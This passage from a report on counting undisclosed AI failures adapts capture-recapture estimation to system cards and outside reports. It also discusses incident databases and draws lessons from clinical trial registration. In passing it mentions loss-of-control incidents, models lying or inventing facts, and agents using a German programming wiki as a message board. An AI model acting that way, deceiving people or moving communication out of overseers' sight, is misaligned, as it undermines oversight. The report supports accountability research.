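Reading the card can also raise the estimate, because a researcher who wants a new finding may avoid the failures it lists. If that cut the overlap from 12 to 6 while outsiders still found 20 failures, the estimate would be 100. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* describes errors in both directions in surveys of drug users.

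Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call cases that pass from one list to the other "precaptured". They compare them to fish moved from one net to another, which can't be used to estimate how many fish are in the lake. Their main example is an attempt to count users of heroin and crack cocaine in England from lists of people in treatment, under arrest and on probation. The lists held 192,551 people, some of whom courts and police had sent from one list to another. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly but gave totals from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rule for choosing a model would have picked the one that gave 927,000, which experts considered infeasible.

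Jones and colleagues advise analysts to choose lists that do not draw on each other or, failing that, to record where each case came from and when, so that they can remove the precaptured ones. For AI failures, this means noting whether an outside report cites the card and whether it came out before the card. If it came out before, the outsiders cannot have copied from the card, though the developer may have copied from them. Removing every report that cites the card can overcorrect, because outsiders would have found some of those failures anyway. In the example, this would make the estimate of 64 too high.

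A third list helps, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends at least three, because analysts need an additional source to check whether two lists are independent. Other problems remain even then:

- **Some failures are easier to find than others.** The obvious ones end up on both lists, which makes the estimate too low.
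- **Matching is a matter of judgement.** If the compiler mistakes two reports of one failure for two failures, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. *Adult mortality before and during the first wave of COVID-19 pandemic* describes the same problem with people's names in Yemen. In the example, finding 10 matches instead of 12 gives a total of 60, while finding 14 gives 43.
- **The method needs two lists.** C has no cards, so it has no overlap from which to estimate anything.

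The compiler must also keep every report of a failure, because a record of only first reports has no overlap. Even then, the overlap is likely to be incomplete, since outsiders seldom have a reason to publish a failure that is already in a card. The missing overlap would make the estimate too high, while outsiders who follow the card make it too low. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) can treat its estimate of unrecorded deaths as conservative if the media mostly echo other sources. A compiler of AI failures can't assume this and should publish the estimate, if at all, as a rough check with the likely errors beside it.

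### Incident databases as the outsiders' list

A search found no public database with a field for whether the developer or an outsider reported a failure first. The AI Incident Database, one of the largest, comes fairly close. It collects news reports and other public accounts of harm or near harm involving AI, and held 6,173 reports in May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a talk by its founder, Sean McGregor. It records the date and publisher of each report, and its *Apps and Summaries* page offers a view of the time between each incident and its first report. A compiler could check whether the developer published the earliest report of each incident, though an earlier one may exist outside the database. That check is harder in AIAAIC, another large database, which has no fields for who submitted an incident or where the reports came from, according to *Advancing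 Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025).

The registry of Kumar and colleagues may be the best starting point for agent failures. It links each record to a source and labels how the event became public, for example through a research demonstration or an attack on real users. The labels do not show whether a developer or an outsider made the event public, but someone compiling a count could add that. The registry covers only failures connected to tools, permissions or other features of agents, so it leaves out much of what system cards report, such as invented facts.

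The AI Incident Database has a different bias. A failure that a developer found in a laboratory test and described in a card usually harmed nobody, so it would not normally qualify. A count based on the database alone would miss most developer-first disclosures. Developers also add little to it after an incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found public responses, such as an acknowledgement from a developer, for only 48 of 962 incidents. McGregor's *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) attributes much of this reluctance to the law, arguing that a company that records harm done by its AI may be creating evidence for people who want to sue it.

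The totals also depend on what the editors choose to research. The database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, including a group from Kosovo. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that he noticed reports of fake election videos there and then searched back through the local press. He warns against using such groups to judge how often harm occurs. Publicity can have a similar effect. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, a project with British government funding, recorded over 300 cases in July, nearly twice as many as in June. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems that month, so increased attention may explain part of the rise.

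Databases also reuse each other's reports. MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to reclassify the AI Incident Database's reports. Every incident in the tracker is therefore also in the database, so using the two as separate lists for capture-recapture would give an estimate of zero missing incidents.

### What medicine did about unpublished trials

Medicine has a similar problem with clinical trials. If researchers publish only the trials in which a drug worked, the drug looks better than it is. The main remedy is to make them register a trial before anyone knows the result. *Clinical trial registration and reporting* sets out the rules. Leading medical journals consider a trial for publication only if the researchers registered it before enrolling participants. A 2007 US law requires researchers to register certain trials publicly on ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling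 the first participant, and to post results within 12 months of collecting the final data on the main outcome. They must also state in advance what they will measure and when. Anyone can then see whether a result is missing or the researchers reported a different outcome from the one they planned.

The law seems to have worked for the trials it covers. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compares trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs from before and after the law took effect.

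| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Trials on the register | 65 of 101 (64%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| Trials with results on the register | 10 of 101 (10%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| Trials without a positive result that went unpublished | 10 of 29 | 0 of 6 |
| Trials without a positive result that researchers published with a misleading interpretation | 7 of 29 | 1 of 6 |

The last two rows matter most because they show whether unwelcome results reached readers. However, six trials are too few to establish how much the law helped. All of these trials supported drugs that won approval, and other changes in the same years may have contributed.

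Compliance is much weaker where the law does not apply. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 overdue trials without results in October 2020, and by its count the American law covered only four of them. Researchers can also evade a register. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites a finding that some left finished trials marked "ongoing" to avoid disclosing results. Google's "preview" label similarly delayed the full Gemini 2.5 Pro report, whatever Google's reasons for using it.

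California's deadline for transparency reports resembles the deadline for trial results, although it covers only catastrophic risk. None of the laws described earlier makes developers list their safety tests before running them. Such a list would reveal tests that a developer ran but left out of the card, which no count can currently allow for. It would also have to include models that developers use only internally. Listing tests in advance suits planned measurements, such as how often a model lies or invents facts, but would do little for failures that nobody thought to test for, such as agents using a German programming wiki as a message board.
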